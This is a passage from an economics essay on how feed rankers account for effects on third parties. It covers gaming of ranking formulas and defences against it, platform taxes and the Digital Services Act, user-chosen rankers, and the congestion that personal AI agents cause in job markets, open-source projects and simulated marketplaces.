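| Posing as a member of the other side | Bridging scores | Predicted |

"Predicted" means that the tactic would work under the formula. People have surely tried some of these tactics, but that wouldn't show how much the tactics could change a spillover term. The complaints from publishers and political parties after Facebook's 2018 change are better evidence that creators respond to what a ranker counts, although those creators mostly changed what they posted instead of faking signals.

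On Facebook's 2018 scale, if ten friends each wrote a long comment on each of the others' posts, every post would earn 270 points, the same as 270 likes. Under LinkedIn's first rule, the ranker would stop favouring these friends, because someone who expects nine responses has a creator value of about 0.0001.

Users can game LinkedIn's rule in the opposite way. In the earlier example, Tom expected three responses and his post scored 0.241, against 0.248 for Joe's. If Tom posted from a new account with no expected feedback, and Nina liked the post just as much, his post would score 0.260 and beat Joe's. Under LinkedIn's later model, he could stop posting whenever feedback dropped and return when it picked up, until his record showed that he needed encouragement. He would lose weeks of readers, so this is probably less attractive than opening another account.

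Tom's friends could silence Ruth by mass-reporting her reply to her abusers. Suppose one viewer in a thousand normally reports a post, and 5,000 people have seen the reply. Fifty extra reports would raise the total from about 5 to 55. A ranker that treated reports as evidence of harm would then hide the reply when Ruth most needed an audience.

Bridging scores can resist one-sided campaigns only if the system assigns users to the right sides. The post attacking opponents of the school merger had 70% approval among supporters and 4% among opponents, for a score of 0.03. Suppose the opponents' figure comes from 100 people, and 20 supporters get themselves classified as opponents by liking posts against the merger for a few weeks. If all 20 then approve of the attack, the opponents' approval rises to 20% and the score to 0.14, above the 0.09 for the guide to the new bus routes.

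### Users who steer a ranker together

Some users manipulate rankers without meaning to cheat anyone. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports that 32 of 100 surveyed users had deliberately engaged with posts, or avoided doing so, to influence what others saw. The paper also cites organized campaigns to boost posts by authors whom users believed the algorithm was suppressing, including authors from marginalized groups.

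In their model, such a campaign could help because the ranker can't learn every taste and keeps only the strongest patterns in users' ratings. Imagine 100 popular topics with 100 separate fans each, plus four people who care only about bees. If every fan rates their topic 1, a topic's strength is the square root of its number of fans, which is 10 for each popular topic and 2 for bees. A ranker that drops patterns weaker than 3 will never learn that the four like bees, so it shows them popular posts they don't care about.

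Now one fan of each popular topic starts engaging with posts about bees at half strength. The bee pattern's strength rises to about 5.4, so the ranker keeps it and shows the four bee fans posts about bees. Nobody's recommendations get worse, because the hundred helpers rate their own favourites higher and still see them. If the helpers had rated bees above their favourites, the ranker would have started showing them bee posts as well.

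Fedorova and colleagues prove that this works when the group's size and the strength of its ratings meet certain conditions. A service that profits from engagement also gains, because the campaign adds engagement, even though the organizers may see it as a protest. However, the welfare total leaves out the helpers' time, and the effort of a hundred people feigning an interest in bees may outweigh the benefit to the four readers.

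The researchers also simulated a campaign on data from Goodreads, a site where people log and rate books. They had 80% of the users who mainly read the 30 most popular young-adult books add books by ten little-known writers. A real campaign would probably recruit a smaller share. A recommender trained on the altered records gave much better suggestions to readers of those writers, with hardly any loss of accuracy overall.

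These records don't show people's motives. A hundred people could promote Tom's post about Ruth in exactly the same way, and a filter that discarded coordinated engagement would stop both campaigns. A company could instead check whether recipients are glad to get the promoted posts. That would identify the bee campaign as useful but wouldn't help Ruth.

### Defences

A cap limits how much the spillover term can add to or subtract from a score. It is easy to implement and deals with several problems at once. In the earlier example, a cap of 5 would limit both the post with a 50-unit glitch and the thread of 200 comments. But a cap also undervalues posts that really do have large effects, such as a flood warning. A company can reduce this problem by capping what any one person contributes. If each commenter counts once a month for a given creator, ten friends who console Cara all count, while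 ten people who trade comments daily soon stop adding to the score.

Using signals that are harder to fake directly reduces what people gain from cheating. A private message that a friend sends Joe a week later is better evidence than a comment in the first minute. But such signals are rarer, so predictions of them are noisier, and the rule from Milli and colleagues would give those predictions less weight. Keeping the formula secret also makes faking harder. But Immorlica and colleagues suggest that openness could raise quality by making gaming easier. In their example, though, readers don't necessarily benefit from the extra quality.

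A language model can distinguish condolences from insults in a thread, which a count of comments can't. Gaming it takes more work than adding "comment YES" to a post, but is still possible. Tom might disguise an insult as "thoughts and prayers for our brave head teacher", for example. The ranker also searches thousands of posts for those the model rates highest, so it will tend to find posts the model has rated too highly. Because this is the same noise problem as before, the company should shrink the model's ratings too.

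A company can use surveys to detect these problems, but only if it keeps some answers out of the ranking. Tom has little to gain from faking an answer that doesn't affect his rank. If predicted benefits to other people rise by 30% in a year and the held-out answers stay flat, the company has probably selected noise or rewarded gaming.

Periodic cluster-randomized experiments can show whether the term's predictions still hold. But a small or short test will miss most gaming, because creators respond to what the whole service rewards and need time to learn what that is. Milli and colleagues point out that experiments on producers are also hard to run alongside experiments on users. They propose tracking indirect signs, such as whether the weights favour low-quality sites, since promoting such sites probably encourages more of them.

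I would start with caps and held-out surveys, because neither requires the company to know in advance how people will cheat.

### When to leave the term out

For unrelated, bell-shaped values like those in the first table, leaving out the spillover term beats adding the raw estimate when

σ² > τ² (1 + τ²/σᵥ²)

where σᵥ is the standard deviation of value to the viewer. With τ and σᵥ both 1, the limit is an error with a standard deviation of 1.41. The errors in the table had a standard deviation of 2, which is why the raw estimate did so badly.

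A correctly shrunk estimate does at least as well on average as no estimate, but only if the company knows how large the errors are and nobody changes their behavior in response to the term. In the table, the shrunk estimate gained 0.25 units per post. If adding it led creators to turn one in ten of the posts shown into bait, each losing 3 units, the loss would be 0.3 units per post. This exceeds the gain, so the company should leave the term out. The company should also leave it out if the estimate tends to be higher when the true effect is lower, as a count of expected comments might be. Shrinking such an estimate reduces the harm, but no positive weight makes it useful.

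Leaving out the term treats every post as having the same effect on other people. That is probably close enough for posts about bread and gardening, but much less accurate for posts about a named private person, some of which do serious harm. If τ is 3 for those posts and the errors still have a standard deviation of 2, even the raw estimate easily passes the test. So a company could include the term for posts like Tom's and omit it for the rest, as long as it can tell which posts are about somebody like Ruth.

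## Taxing platforms or changing the ranker

Even a company that could measure Ruth's distress exactly might ignore it. If the company demotes Tom's post, it loses some of Nina's attention, which it sells to advertisers, and Ruth pays it nothing for sparing her. A company has a commercial reason to count an effect on other people only if the effect changes how much somebody uses the service.

### Whose welfare affects profit

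Some effects on others change the platform's profit. If a kind comment keeps Joe posting about bread, his readers come back and see more adverts, so LinkedIn could expect to gain by adding effects on creators to its ranking score. Harm reduces profit only if people leave or spend less time on the service because of it. Ruth's son has no account to close, and Ruth needs hers for the parents' group, so she'll probably stay however miserable it makes her.

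The company also has reason to care about some users more than others. Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, traced this problem to the limited information in prices. A firm choosing its product's quality watches the customers who are close to leaving, because only their decisions change its sales. Customers who would stay anyway may value an improvement far more, but the firm can't learn that from their purchases.

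Suppose a service earns $4 a month from each of 1,000 users and is considering a gentler ranker that would show fewer quarrels. 900 users would stay either way and would each gain 3 units from the change. The other 100 enjoy the quarrels and are close to leaving. Each would lose up to 1 unit, and 30 would quit. Users as a whole would gain at least 2,600 units, but the company would lose $120 a month, so it keeps the old ranker. To correct this, a regulator would need to know the average value of the change to all users, as Spence points out, but records of who quits provide information only about the 100 who were close to leaving.

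Weyl (2009), in *A Price Theory of Multi-Sided Platforms*, applies the idea to services whose users affect one another, and finds that a profit-maximizing platform counts those effects only on users who are close to leaving. His example is a newspaper whose loyal readers dislike adverts more than its occasional readers do. Such a newspaper carries too many adverts, but it would carry too few if its loyal readers minded them less than occasional readers do. Weyl offers this as an illustration and mentions research suggesting that newspaper readers don't mind adverts at all. Tan and Wright (2018), in *A Price Theory of Multi-sided Platforms: Comment*, add that his results explain a platform's incentive to change a price slightly, but that the total error in the price can be very different.

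These models cover only users. A company that gave all its users equal attention would still have no commercial reason to consider Ruth's son, who is not a user.

### Three ways to change the ranking

A government can charge the company for harm, regulate the ranker, or leave the company to change on its own.

| Instrument | Who needs to know the size of the harm | What changes | What stays the same |
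|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on something harmful | The government, to set the rate | The company cuts back until further cuts cost more than the tax | Harm from anything the tax doesn't cover |
| Rule about the ranker | The government, to set the limit | The company meets the limit | Harm within the limit |
| Voluntary change | The company | The company makes changes that pay, or that managers think worth the cost | Costly harm to people who won't or can't leave |

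Companies sometimes accept a cost voluntarily, to protect their reputation or because their staff insist. But the cost can be easier to measure than the benefit, as when Instagram found that hiding likes reduced revenue by about 1%. Competition makes voluntary change harder still. Suppose two services would each lose 1% of their revenue if both adopted a gentler ranker, but a service that did so alone would lose 8% as users moved to its rival. Both might accept the 1% loss, but neither would adopt the ranker first. A tax or rule that covers both services removes the disadvantage of going first.

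### Which taxes affect the ranking

Let x be the ranker that a company chooses, R(x) its revenue and C(x) its costs. Without a tax, the company maximizes

R(x) − C(x)

If ranker x brings in revenue R(x) at cost C(x), a tax on profit at rate t leaves the platform with (1 − t)[R(x) − C(x)]. Every ranker's profit shrinks in the same proportion, so the most profitable ranker stays the same. A tax on revenue leaves (1 − t)R(x) − C(x), which also doesn't change the best choice if costs are the same for every ranker. A charge of τ for each unit of harm H(x) leaves R(x) − C(x) − τH(x), which reduces profit most for the rankers that do the most harm.

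In the next example, a lively ranker earns 100 and does 40 units of harm to other people, while a gentle one earns 90 and does 10 units of harm. Each costs 50 to run.

| Tax | Profit with the lively ranker | Profit with the gentle ranker | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 40 | Lively |
| 30% of profit | 35 | 28 | Lively |
| 10% of revenue | 40 | 31 | Lively |
| 1 per unit of harm | 10 | 30 | Gentle |

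Any charge above a third of a unit would have been enough, so the government's estimate of the harm can be quite rough here.

A revenue tax does affect the choice when the rankers cost different amounts, and it can lead the company to choose the worse one. Suppose the gentle ranker needs more moderators but keeps people on the service longer, earning 108 and costing 57. Without a tax, its profit is 51, against 50 for the lively ranker. A 20% tax on revenue reduces these profits to 29.4 and 30, making the lively ranker more profitable, because the company pays the full cost of the extra moderators but keeps only four-fifths of the extra revenue.

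### A tax on likes and shares

Taxing harm directly requires someone to measure it. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, *Journal of Public Economics*, 2026) instead proposes an "engagement tax" on the likes and shares that help to cause the harm, and models how a platform would respond.

People in the model want to learn a number, such as how much good a vaccine does. Everyone starts with a private hunch. News items give estimates, and both the hunches and the estimates are scattered around the truth in a bell curve. A reader can tell from a headline only which side an item is on. Most people prefer to click on items from their own side, and everyone is more likely to click on items near the top.

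After reading an item, a person may "highlight" it by liking or sharing it. Each click adds 1 to the item's popularity, and a highlight adds another η. The ranker sorts items by popularity, so the externality is each reader's effect on what the next reader sees. If η is zero, a highlight has no effect on other readers.

The model assumes that people highlight only items close to their own view, and that people with extreme views highlight more. In the simplest version, the chance that someone is the type to highlight anything is

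1 − exp(−z²/2)

where z is how far their hunch is from the centre, in standard deviations. The chance is 0 at the centre, 39% at one standard deviation and 86% at two.

Suppose a moderate item gets 0.05 highlights per click and an extreme one gets 0.30. If η is 0, a click on either adds 1 to its popularity. If η is 100, a click adds an average of 6 for the moderate item and 31 for the extreme one. The extreme item rises in the ranking, so more people read it and some of them highlight it. In a simulation by Germano and colleagues, raising η from 0 to 100 increased misinformation, measured as the average distance between what people read and the truth, from 2.4 to 3.6. It also increased polarization, the gap between what the two sides read, from 1.8 to 2.8. Engagement rose too, because more people found something they were willing to highlight.

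The platform in the model maximizes clicks plus highlights, minus a tax of τ per highlight. Germano and colleagues conclude that the platform's best η falls as the tax rises. By their own assumptions, though, it falls all at once. Everyone clicks on exactly one item, so N people always produce N clicks. If H is the number of highlights, profit is

N + H − τH = N + (1 − τ)H

If the tax is below 1, more highlights still mean more profit, so the platform chooses the highest η it can, but above 1 highlights lose money and the best η is zero. Suppose 1,000 readers produce 300 highlights with a high η and 100 with none. A tax of 0.9 leaves profits of 1,030 and 1,010, so the platform keeps the high η and the tax only changes who gets the money. A tax of 1.1 leaves 970 and 990, so the platform stops counting highlights.

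A gradual response would need something else in the model, such as advertisers who avoid extreme posts, a possibility that Germano and colleagues mention. Without it, a government has to know what a highlight is worth to the company, and it can only turn the weight on or off. The model also doesn't settle which is better. Its measure of social welfare is

ψ × engagement − (1 − ψ) × misinformation × polarization

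and the best η is close to zero when ψ is small and as large as possible when ψ is near 1. Somebody still has to choose ψ.

The result depends heavily on extreme people highlighting more. If everybody is equally likely to highlight, most highlights come from the middle, where most people are. Raising η from 0 to 100 then reduces misinformation from 2.4 to 1.7 and polarization from 1.8 to 1.3, while engagement still rises. In this case, a tax that stopped the platform counting highlights would leave people worse informed. Germano and colleagues think highlighting follows this pattern for sport and entertainment. They cite data on more than 10 million American Facebook users, in which sharing was concentrated at the political extremes for hard news but not for soft news. They therefore suggest the tax might cover only subjects such as politics and health. The platform or the government would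 then have to classify posts, which is one of the tasks the tax was meant to avoid.

The model also puts the truth roughly in the middle of people's opinions. Germano and colleagues acknowledge that the results may change if the truth lies far to one side. Moderate items would then be wrong too, and some extreme ones would be nearly right.

### Evidence from Facebook's 2018 change

Germano and colleagues treat Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" update as a rise in η and look for its effects in surveys. In Italy, they compared people who used the internet to form political opinions with those who didn't, from June 2017 to June 2018. After the update, the share who placed themselves outside the moderate centre rose by about 5 percentage points more among the internet users, from an average of 36% in the whole sample. In the United States, they compared Facebook users with users of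 other social media. The share calling themselves very liberal or very conservative rose by 4 to 7 points more among Facebook users, from an average of 19%, though the lowest estimate wasn't significant at the usual threshold.

Hostility between parties also rose among the Italian internet users. The article's text gives the increase as around 0.9 standard deviations, but its table implies about 0.12 (an increase of 0.067 on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.57).

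The Italian survey had no questions about Facebook, so the comparison also reflects anything else that changed online that year. Italy was also preparing for an election. Leaving out January to March made the estimates larger, which is some evidence that the election doesn't explain them, but a campaign could have lasting effects on people who follow politics online.

Large experiments around the 2020 US election provide contrary evidence. Removing reshares from people's Facebook feeds reduced clicks on partisan news but had no significant effect on political attitudes. Germano and colleagues reply that those experiments lasted only three months and changed the feeds of a small share of users, so they would miss effects that build up when everybody's feed changes. This reply is reasonable because randomizing individuals measures spillovers badly, but it doesn't show that the effects exist.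 The surveys are modest evidence that the weight matters and don't test how a company would respond to the tax.

### Taxing advertising instead

The best-known proposals tax revenue from digital adverts. The economist Paul Romer's version starts at 5% on annual revenue between $5 billion and $10 billion and reaches 72.5% above $60 billion, according to The Statesman's *Taxing gatekeepers~II*. Acemoglu and Johnson, in *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising*, propose a flat rate, which MIT Sloan reports as 50% of revenue above $500 million. A company with $10 billion of advertising revenue would owe $250 million under Romer's schedule and $4.75 billion under theirs.

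Both proposals are mainly meant to change how companies earn money. Brookings describes Romer's goal as pushing companies from adverts to subscriptions. Suppose a service can earn 100 from adverts or 70 from subscriptions, and costs 50 to run either way. A 10% tax on advertising revenue leaves a profit of 40 from adverts, compared with 20 from subscriptions. A 50% tax leaves no profit from adverts, so the company switches to subscriptions.

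A subscription service has less reason to keep people scrolling, which would help Nina if she regrets her evenings online. It might do little for Ruth, because a company that depends on subscribers will want to please them, and some of them enjoy Tom's posts. An advertising tax therefore addresses harm to a feed's viewers more directly than harm to other people.

Maryland passed the first American tax of this kind in 2021, at rates from 2.5% to 10%. The state aimed to raise about $250 million a year, largely for schools, according to the Associated Press's *Maryland Tax Court Voids Digital Ad Tax* (2026). Rates that low were unlikely to make a company change its business or its ranker. In August 2026, the Maryland Tax Court struck the tax down and ordered refunds to Apple, Google and Peacock TV. It found that exempting print and billboard adverts broke a federal law against taxing online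 commerce more heavily than similar offline services. It also objected that the rate depended on a company's worldwide revenue. Avalara's *Maryland digital ad tax struck down* (2026) reports that the state had collected about $535.5 million without spending it, and that the president of the state senate promised an appeal.

The ruling could weaken newer taxes in Illinois, Utah and Washington. But ITEP, a research group that favours taxing adverts, expects most such laws to survive in court. A state could avoid part of the problem by taxing all advertising.

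### A price or a limit

In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman compared taxes with limits for cases where a government doesn't know how much compliance will cost firms. A tax fixes the cost of the last step a firm takes to comply but leaves the amount of the regulated activity uncertain, while a limit does the reverse.

Suppose a government wants a ranker to stop showing some hostile posts. When the ranker has removed q thousand a day, removing the next thousand costs the company and its willing viewers q + θ, where θ is either 4 or −4. Only the company knows which. The government can tax hostile posts at 10 per thousand shown, or order the company to remove 10,000 a day. With the tax, the company removes 6,000 a day if θ is 4 and 14,000 if θ is −4.

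| Harm prevented by removing the next thousand | Best number to remove | Average loss with the tax | Average loss with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | 6,000 or 14,000 | 0 | 8 |
| 40 − 3q | 9,000 or 11,000 | 18 | 2 |

The losses are relative to what a fully informed government would achieve. When every post does the same harm, the tax is better because the company removes more when removal is cheap. When harm climbs steeply with the number of posts left in feeds, the order is better because it keeps that number predictable. Weitzman's general result is

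advantage of the tax = σ² (c − b) / (2c²)

where σ² is the variance of θ, c is how fast the cost of the next removal rises, and b is how fast the harm it prevents falls. The tax wins when c is larger than b. Uncertainty about the harm doesn't favour either instrument unless the harm is related to the cost.

For everyday rudeness, one more post probably does about as much harm as the last, which favours a tax. But when incitement spreads through sharing, the same increase in the sharing rate adds far more views if the rate is already high. If each view leads to 0.6 further views instead of 0.5, a thousand original views lead to 500 more shared views, while a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 leads to 5,000 more. Where such posts could lead to violence, a limit on resharing is safer than a tax, which a company might decide to pay.

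### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess "systemic risks" every year, including risks to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. They must consider how their recommender systems contribute to these risks and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, which can include changing the ranker (Articles 34 and 35). The Act doesn't set a price or a limit for harm from ranking, but independent auditors check the services' work. Each service must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

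So the company makes the first estimate of the harm, although it gains if the estimate is low. The auditors and the European Commission can challenge the estimate, and the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Unlike a revenue tax, a fine depends on what the ranker does, so it can affect the ranking if it is likely enough. If a harmful ranker adds 1% to turnover and brings a 10% chance of the maximum fine each year, the expected fine is 0.6% of turnover, so the company still expects to gain.

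The Commission issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, fining X €120 million for misleading verification badges, a poor advert archive and restricting researchers' access to data. In January 2026 it extended its investigation of X to the recommender system. In February it preliminarily found that TikTok's design, including its recommender, was addictive. The TikTok finding concerns harm to the viewer, and the Commission did not decide in any of these steps how much weight a ranker may give to replies or shares. Because the Act focuses on systemic risk, it is also better suited to addressing harm to large groups than harm to one head teacher.

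### Speech, competition and measurement

Critics can object that a government which controls ranking controls what people read. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated selecting and ordering posts for a feed as protected expression, but it left open whether that protection covers an algorithm that responds only to how users behave. A formula built from predicted likes and replies may be closer to such an algorithm than to an editor's judgement.

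A tax can also raise free-speech problems. One of the three Maryland rulings, in Peacock's case, relied partly on the First Amendment. In 2025, a federal appeals court had already objected to a clause that barred companies from telling customers about the tax. An engagement tax on every like and share has a strong defense against free-speech objections, since it doesn't depend on what anyone writes. But it would also apply to non-political posts, such as condolences or posts about bread. A tax limited to political posts fits the model better but is harder to defend, because officials would have to decide which posts are political.

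Taxes and rules may also protect the largest companies from competition. A small rival can't spread the cost of auditors over a billion users, and advertisers may pay part of an advertising tax. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank that opposed Maryland's tax, estimated that cheap digital advertising saved the state's businesses and consumers $1.2 billion to $2.0 billion a year. Thresholds that exempt small services partly address this problem, though Tom could then move to one of those services. Companies might also try to move their revenue to places with lower taxes. Romer argues in *FAQs on Targeted Digital Ad Tax* that they have little room to do this because advertising revenue is tied to a user with a location.

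The measurement objection is harder to answer. Governments can count and audit shares, as Germano and colleagues point out, but a share is a poor measure of harm. A single tax rate treats harmful and harmless shares alike, just as a single weight treats all comments alike. Separate rates for different kinds of shares would track harm better, but they need a classifier, and the company that pays the tax will know the classifier's mistakes better than the government does. It may then show users posts that do as much damage but fall outside the taxed category.

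A government could instead require companies to run cluster-randomized tests of major ranking changes and publish the effects on people other than the viewer. This wouldn't set a price on harm, but companies have most of the data needed to set one and currently have little reason to share it.

### Letting people choose their own ranker

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people can often settle externalities by bargaining, if the law defines their rights clearly and bargaining takes little time and money. Fleurbaey and colleagues describe a related idea from Kenneth Arrow, who imagined markets in externalities. For example, everyone affected by a factory's smoke would pay the factory for cleaner air, each at a personal price.

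User-chosen rankers apply part of this thinking to feeds. A service hosts the posts and accounts, and users pick software from any supplier to rank what they see. Bluesky, a social network, already lets people choose among feeds that other users built. If Nina regrets reading quarrels, she can switch rankers without leaving her friends, and neither the company nor the government has to decide what is good for her. Suppliers have a reason to serve users whom a single platform could take for granted, because switching rankers is much easier than leaving the network.

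None of this gives Ruth any say, since Nina chooses the ranker and may want one that finds her more posts like Tom's. Ruth could pay readers to skip such posts. If 1,000 people would each skip Tom's post for $0.10, and Ruth would pay up to $0.50 per person, a deal could leave her and the readers $400 better off in total. But if finding and persuading each reader costs her $1, she won't try. She would also need to know who was about to read the post. Even if she could pay, Tom would have a reason to write about her again, to get her to pay him to stop.

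Giving Ruth the right to block posts about her would reverse the problem. Tom would have to buy her permission to post, but so would a parent with a fair complaint about the school, and Ruth could refuse any offer.

Fleurbaey and colleagues list ways to account for side effects without payment, including altruism, moral norms and joint decisions. Nina might choose a ranker that hides personal attacks because she feels sorry for the people in them. The parents' group might vote for one that applies to all its members, and Ruth could vote too. Both approaches are more promising than bargaining. But the people who most enjoy Tom's posts are the least likely to choose such a ranker, and they can read his posts outside the group.

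## Personal AI agents and the people they affect

A ranker that Nina picks for herself only determines what she reads. A personal AI agent is software that acts for one user. Nina might tell it to write messages, apply for jobs, book a table or bargain over a price, and other people then have to deal with what it sends.

### The agent's objective

An agent could score a possible action a in much the same way as a corrected ranker scores a post:

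score(a) = b(a) + λ × e(a)

For a personal agent, b(a) is the benefit to its user instead of the value to the viewer, e is still the effect on everyone else, and λ is still the weight on that effect. If λ is 0, the agent ignores other people, and if λ is 1, it counts a stranger's loss as much as its user's. A company that runs a feed can choose one λ for all its users, but a user, a developer or a law could set an agent's λ, and two agents in the same negotiation may have different values.

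Suppose a software project pays $500 for each report of a real security flaw, and Omar's agent has drafted a report with a 1% chance of being right. Sending it earns Omar $5 on average. The project, on average, pays that $5, spends $25 of somebody's time checking the report, and gains $10 from the 1% chance of a fix worth $1,000. The net effect on others is −$20, so the score is 5 − 20λ. An agent that ignores other people sends this report and every other report like it, but an agent with a λ above 0.25 doesn't.

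### A hundred applications each

Suppose 1,000 people, including Cara, want 100 jobs, and all of them could do every job equally well. If each person writes five applications, every employer receives 50. The table gives Cara's approximate chance of getting a job.

| What the others do | Cara sends 5 | Cara sends 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Send 5 each | 10% | 86% |
| Send 100 each | 0.5% | 10% |

If only Cara's agent applies for everything, her chance of getting a job rises by 76 percentage points. There are still only 100 jobs, so the other 999 people together lose as much as she gains, about 0.08 points each. Each person does better by applying for all 100 jobs, whatever the others do. Once everyone does, Cara's chance is 10% again, and each employer gets 1,000 applications instead of 50.

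Employers also make worse choices if people suit different jobs. Suppose each person suits only 10 of the jobs and, when letters take effort, writes to five of those 10. An employer with time to read 50 letters reads 50 from suitable applicants. When agents apply everywhere, only about five of the 50 letters it reads come from suitable applicants. If the quality of suitable applicants is spread evenly from 0 to 100, the best of 50 scores 98 on average, and the best of five scores 83.

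### Field evidence from job applications

On Freelancer.com, employers post short jobs and workers bid for them with a price and a cover letter. In April 2023, the site gave members on its more expensive plans a button that wrote a letter tailored to the job. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million bids for 114,244 jobs before and after the launch. They compared workers who had the button with workers who didn't, and measured tailoring by the overlap in keywords between the letter and the job advert.

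The button made letters more tailored. Access to it also raised a worker's chance of hearing back from an employer by 5.2%, although Cui and colleagues warn that this estimate isn't robust.

Across the market, the correlation between tailoring a letter to the advert and hearing back fell by 52% after the button launched. It also fell for letters written without the button, so workers who tailored their own letters got less credit for the effort, a spillover from other people's software. However, the 52% comes from comparing the whole site before and after the launch, and GPT-4 had come out only a month earlier, so some of the fall may be due to GPT-4.

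Employers turned to workers' reputation scores, which depend on past reviews and are harder to fake. The correlation between a worker's score and hearing back from an employer rose by 22%. This probably made it harder for newcomers to get started. Cui and colleagues found no change in total interviewing or hiring, or in wages, but they consider this finding preliminary.

Who gets hired can change even when the total number of hires stays stable. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) builds a model, fitted to behaviour on the same site, in which workers put effort into cover letters and employers infer ability from them. When the researchers simulated a market where letters convey nothing about ability, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. That assumption may be close to the truth, because Cui and colleagues found that the correlation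 between tailoring a letter and receiving a job offer fell below zero.

Neither study observed agents that find jobs and apply for them unattended. Workers on Freelancer.com still had to click, and the site limited how many bids they could make. There are signs of a flood of applications on LinkedIn, which reported 45% more in 2025 than a year earlier, according to a New York Times article that Cui and colleagues cite. The increase alone doesn't show how much of it generative AI caused, though many people blame AI.

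### Field evidence from open-source software

Anyone can propose a change to an open-source program, usually by submitting a pull request. The project's maintainers, many of them volunteers, then have to check it. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) examines more than two million pull requests and issues (bug reports and similar posts) from 294 widely used projects. The researchers forecast trends from earlier data and compared the forecasts with what happened. They found that after 2025 the number of contributions rose while quality and completion fell. The method attributes the whole gap between forecast and outcome to AI, so its estimates would also include the effects of anything else that changed at the same time.

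The clearest case is the cURL project, which makes a data transfer tool and had paid for reports of security flaws for six years. By July 2025, AI-written reports had reduced the share of valid ones to about 5%, and the project ended the payments in January 2026. At that rate, maintainers read about 20 reports to find one real flaw, which takes ten hours if each report takes half an hour.

*To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) reviews how projects govern AI contributions and finds that the most consistent complaint is about the time needed to review code. FastAPI's maintainers call low-effort AI submissions "a Denial-of-service attack on our human effort". The typescript-eslint maintainers object to AI-written descriptions that only restate the code change, because they take time to read and add no information. Projects with strict policies have probably had the worst experiences, so these complaints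 may not be typical.

Maintainers have protected themselves in ways that also shut out useful contributors. Some accept contributions only by invitation, some reject all unsolicited pull requests, and some no longer take outside reports of security flaws. The tldraw project stopped accepting outside pull requests until GitHub, which hosts its code, offers better tools for managing them. A careful beginner who has never used an agent can no longer contribute to such a project, so people who send bad code harm would-be contributors as well as maintainers.

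### Simulated markets

No comparable field data exist for markets where agents deal with one another, so researchers at Microsoft and Arizona State University built a simulated market. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), each customer had an assistant agent and each business had a service agent. The larger version had 100 customers seeking particular dishes or building work and 300 businesses offering them. An assistant could search, exchange messages with businesses, receive offers and pay. The researchers ran each experiment five times, with models released in 2024 and 2025.

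They measured a customer's welfare as

U = V × F − P

where P is the price paid, F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any, and V is twice the average price of the items wanted. If Nina wants dishes that cost $10 on average, the right meal at $9 gives her 11 units and the wrong one costs her 9.

When assistants received the three best matches for each request, the best models came close to the highest possible total. They did worse with an ordinary keyword search, and like the employer with 1,000 letters, they chose worse when they had more to sort through. Raising the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' welfare by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

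All the models also tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a good one. A restaurant in such a market would gain more from speeding up its replies than from improving its food. Each restaurant that replied faster would take business from the others, so the others would have to speed up too, as with the job applications.

Newer models may be less prone to these mistakes. The simulation also leaves out the work of answering messages. One model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, contacted every business it found. With 100 customers and 100 results each, that makes 10,000 conversations for about 100 orders. Software can handle these easily, but a restaurant owner who answers her own messages can't. The welfare total covers only customers, so the time owners spend replying doesn't lower it.

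### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Two leading developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave. One is Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which Mor, Abend and colleagues date to 21 January 2026 in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. In it, Anthropic separates the people whose instructions its model Claude should follow from the people whose interests it should consider. If Claude negotiates for Nina, it should be honest and considerate towards Omar but shouldn't represent him. Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want without breaking the safety codes that protect others.

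When a request could hurt someone, Anthropic wants Claude to weigh the benefits against the harm, including how likely and severe the harm is and how many people it affects. The formula for expected harm from a demoted post uses the same three quantities. Anthropic also lists consent, the vulnerability of those involved and how much difference Claude's action makes. It holds Claude to a higher standard for actions nobody told it to take, and it doesn't regard refusing as automatically safe, because being unhelpful has downsides too.

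The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is more restrictive about acting for others' benefit. It tells models to minimize side effects, to favour approaches that cause little disruption to the user "as well as non-users", and to consider third parties' likely preferences when interpreting an instruction. But models may not adopt their own goals, enforce morality, or act directly to benefit humanity unless explicitly instructed to. If a user is struggling with a colleague, the model can offer advice but must never message the colleague on its own initiative.

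In ranking terms, Anthropic's approach resembles adding λe to the score, letting the model judge how large λ should be, and setting some absolute limits. OpenAI's is closer to maximizing the user's benefit within limits, with a preference for the less disruptive of two ways to do the same job. Both approaches address externalities, but neither developer gives a value for λ.

Congestion is hard to handle under either set of rules. If Cara tells her agent to apply for 100 jobs, she has asked for something legal, and each letter takes an employer at most a minute to read. If 999 other agents are applying anyway, hers adds only a thousandth of the pile, so a model that considers only the effect of its own action will find almost no harm. The developer can see the harm only by considering how the same model will behave for everybody. Anthropic reasons this way about opinions, because Claude talks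 with so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society as a whole, and the same reasoning applies to job applications.

These documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave, and both companies acknowledge that the models don't always behave that way. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call OpenAI's document a "north star" and present tests of how well models follow it. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI commits to optimizing responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the service that does the user no good. This intention is a clear departure from feeds that maximize engagement.

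### Many developers instead of one platform

A feed company that decides to count effects on others can change every feed at once, but a developer of agents controls only its own agents. Suppose one developer serves 200 of the 1,000 applicants and limits them to five applications each, while the agents of the other 800 send 100 each. Each employer gets 810 applications instead of 1,000, which hardly helps. That developer's customers have a 0.6% chance of a job, compared with 12% for everyone else, so they will soon switch to another agent.

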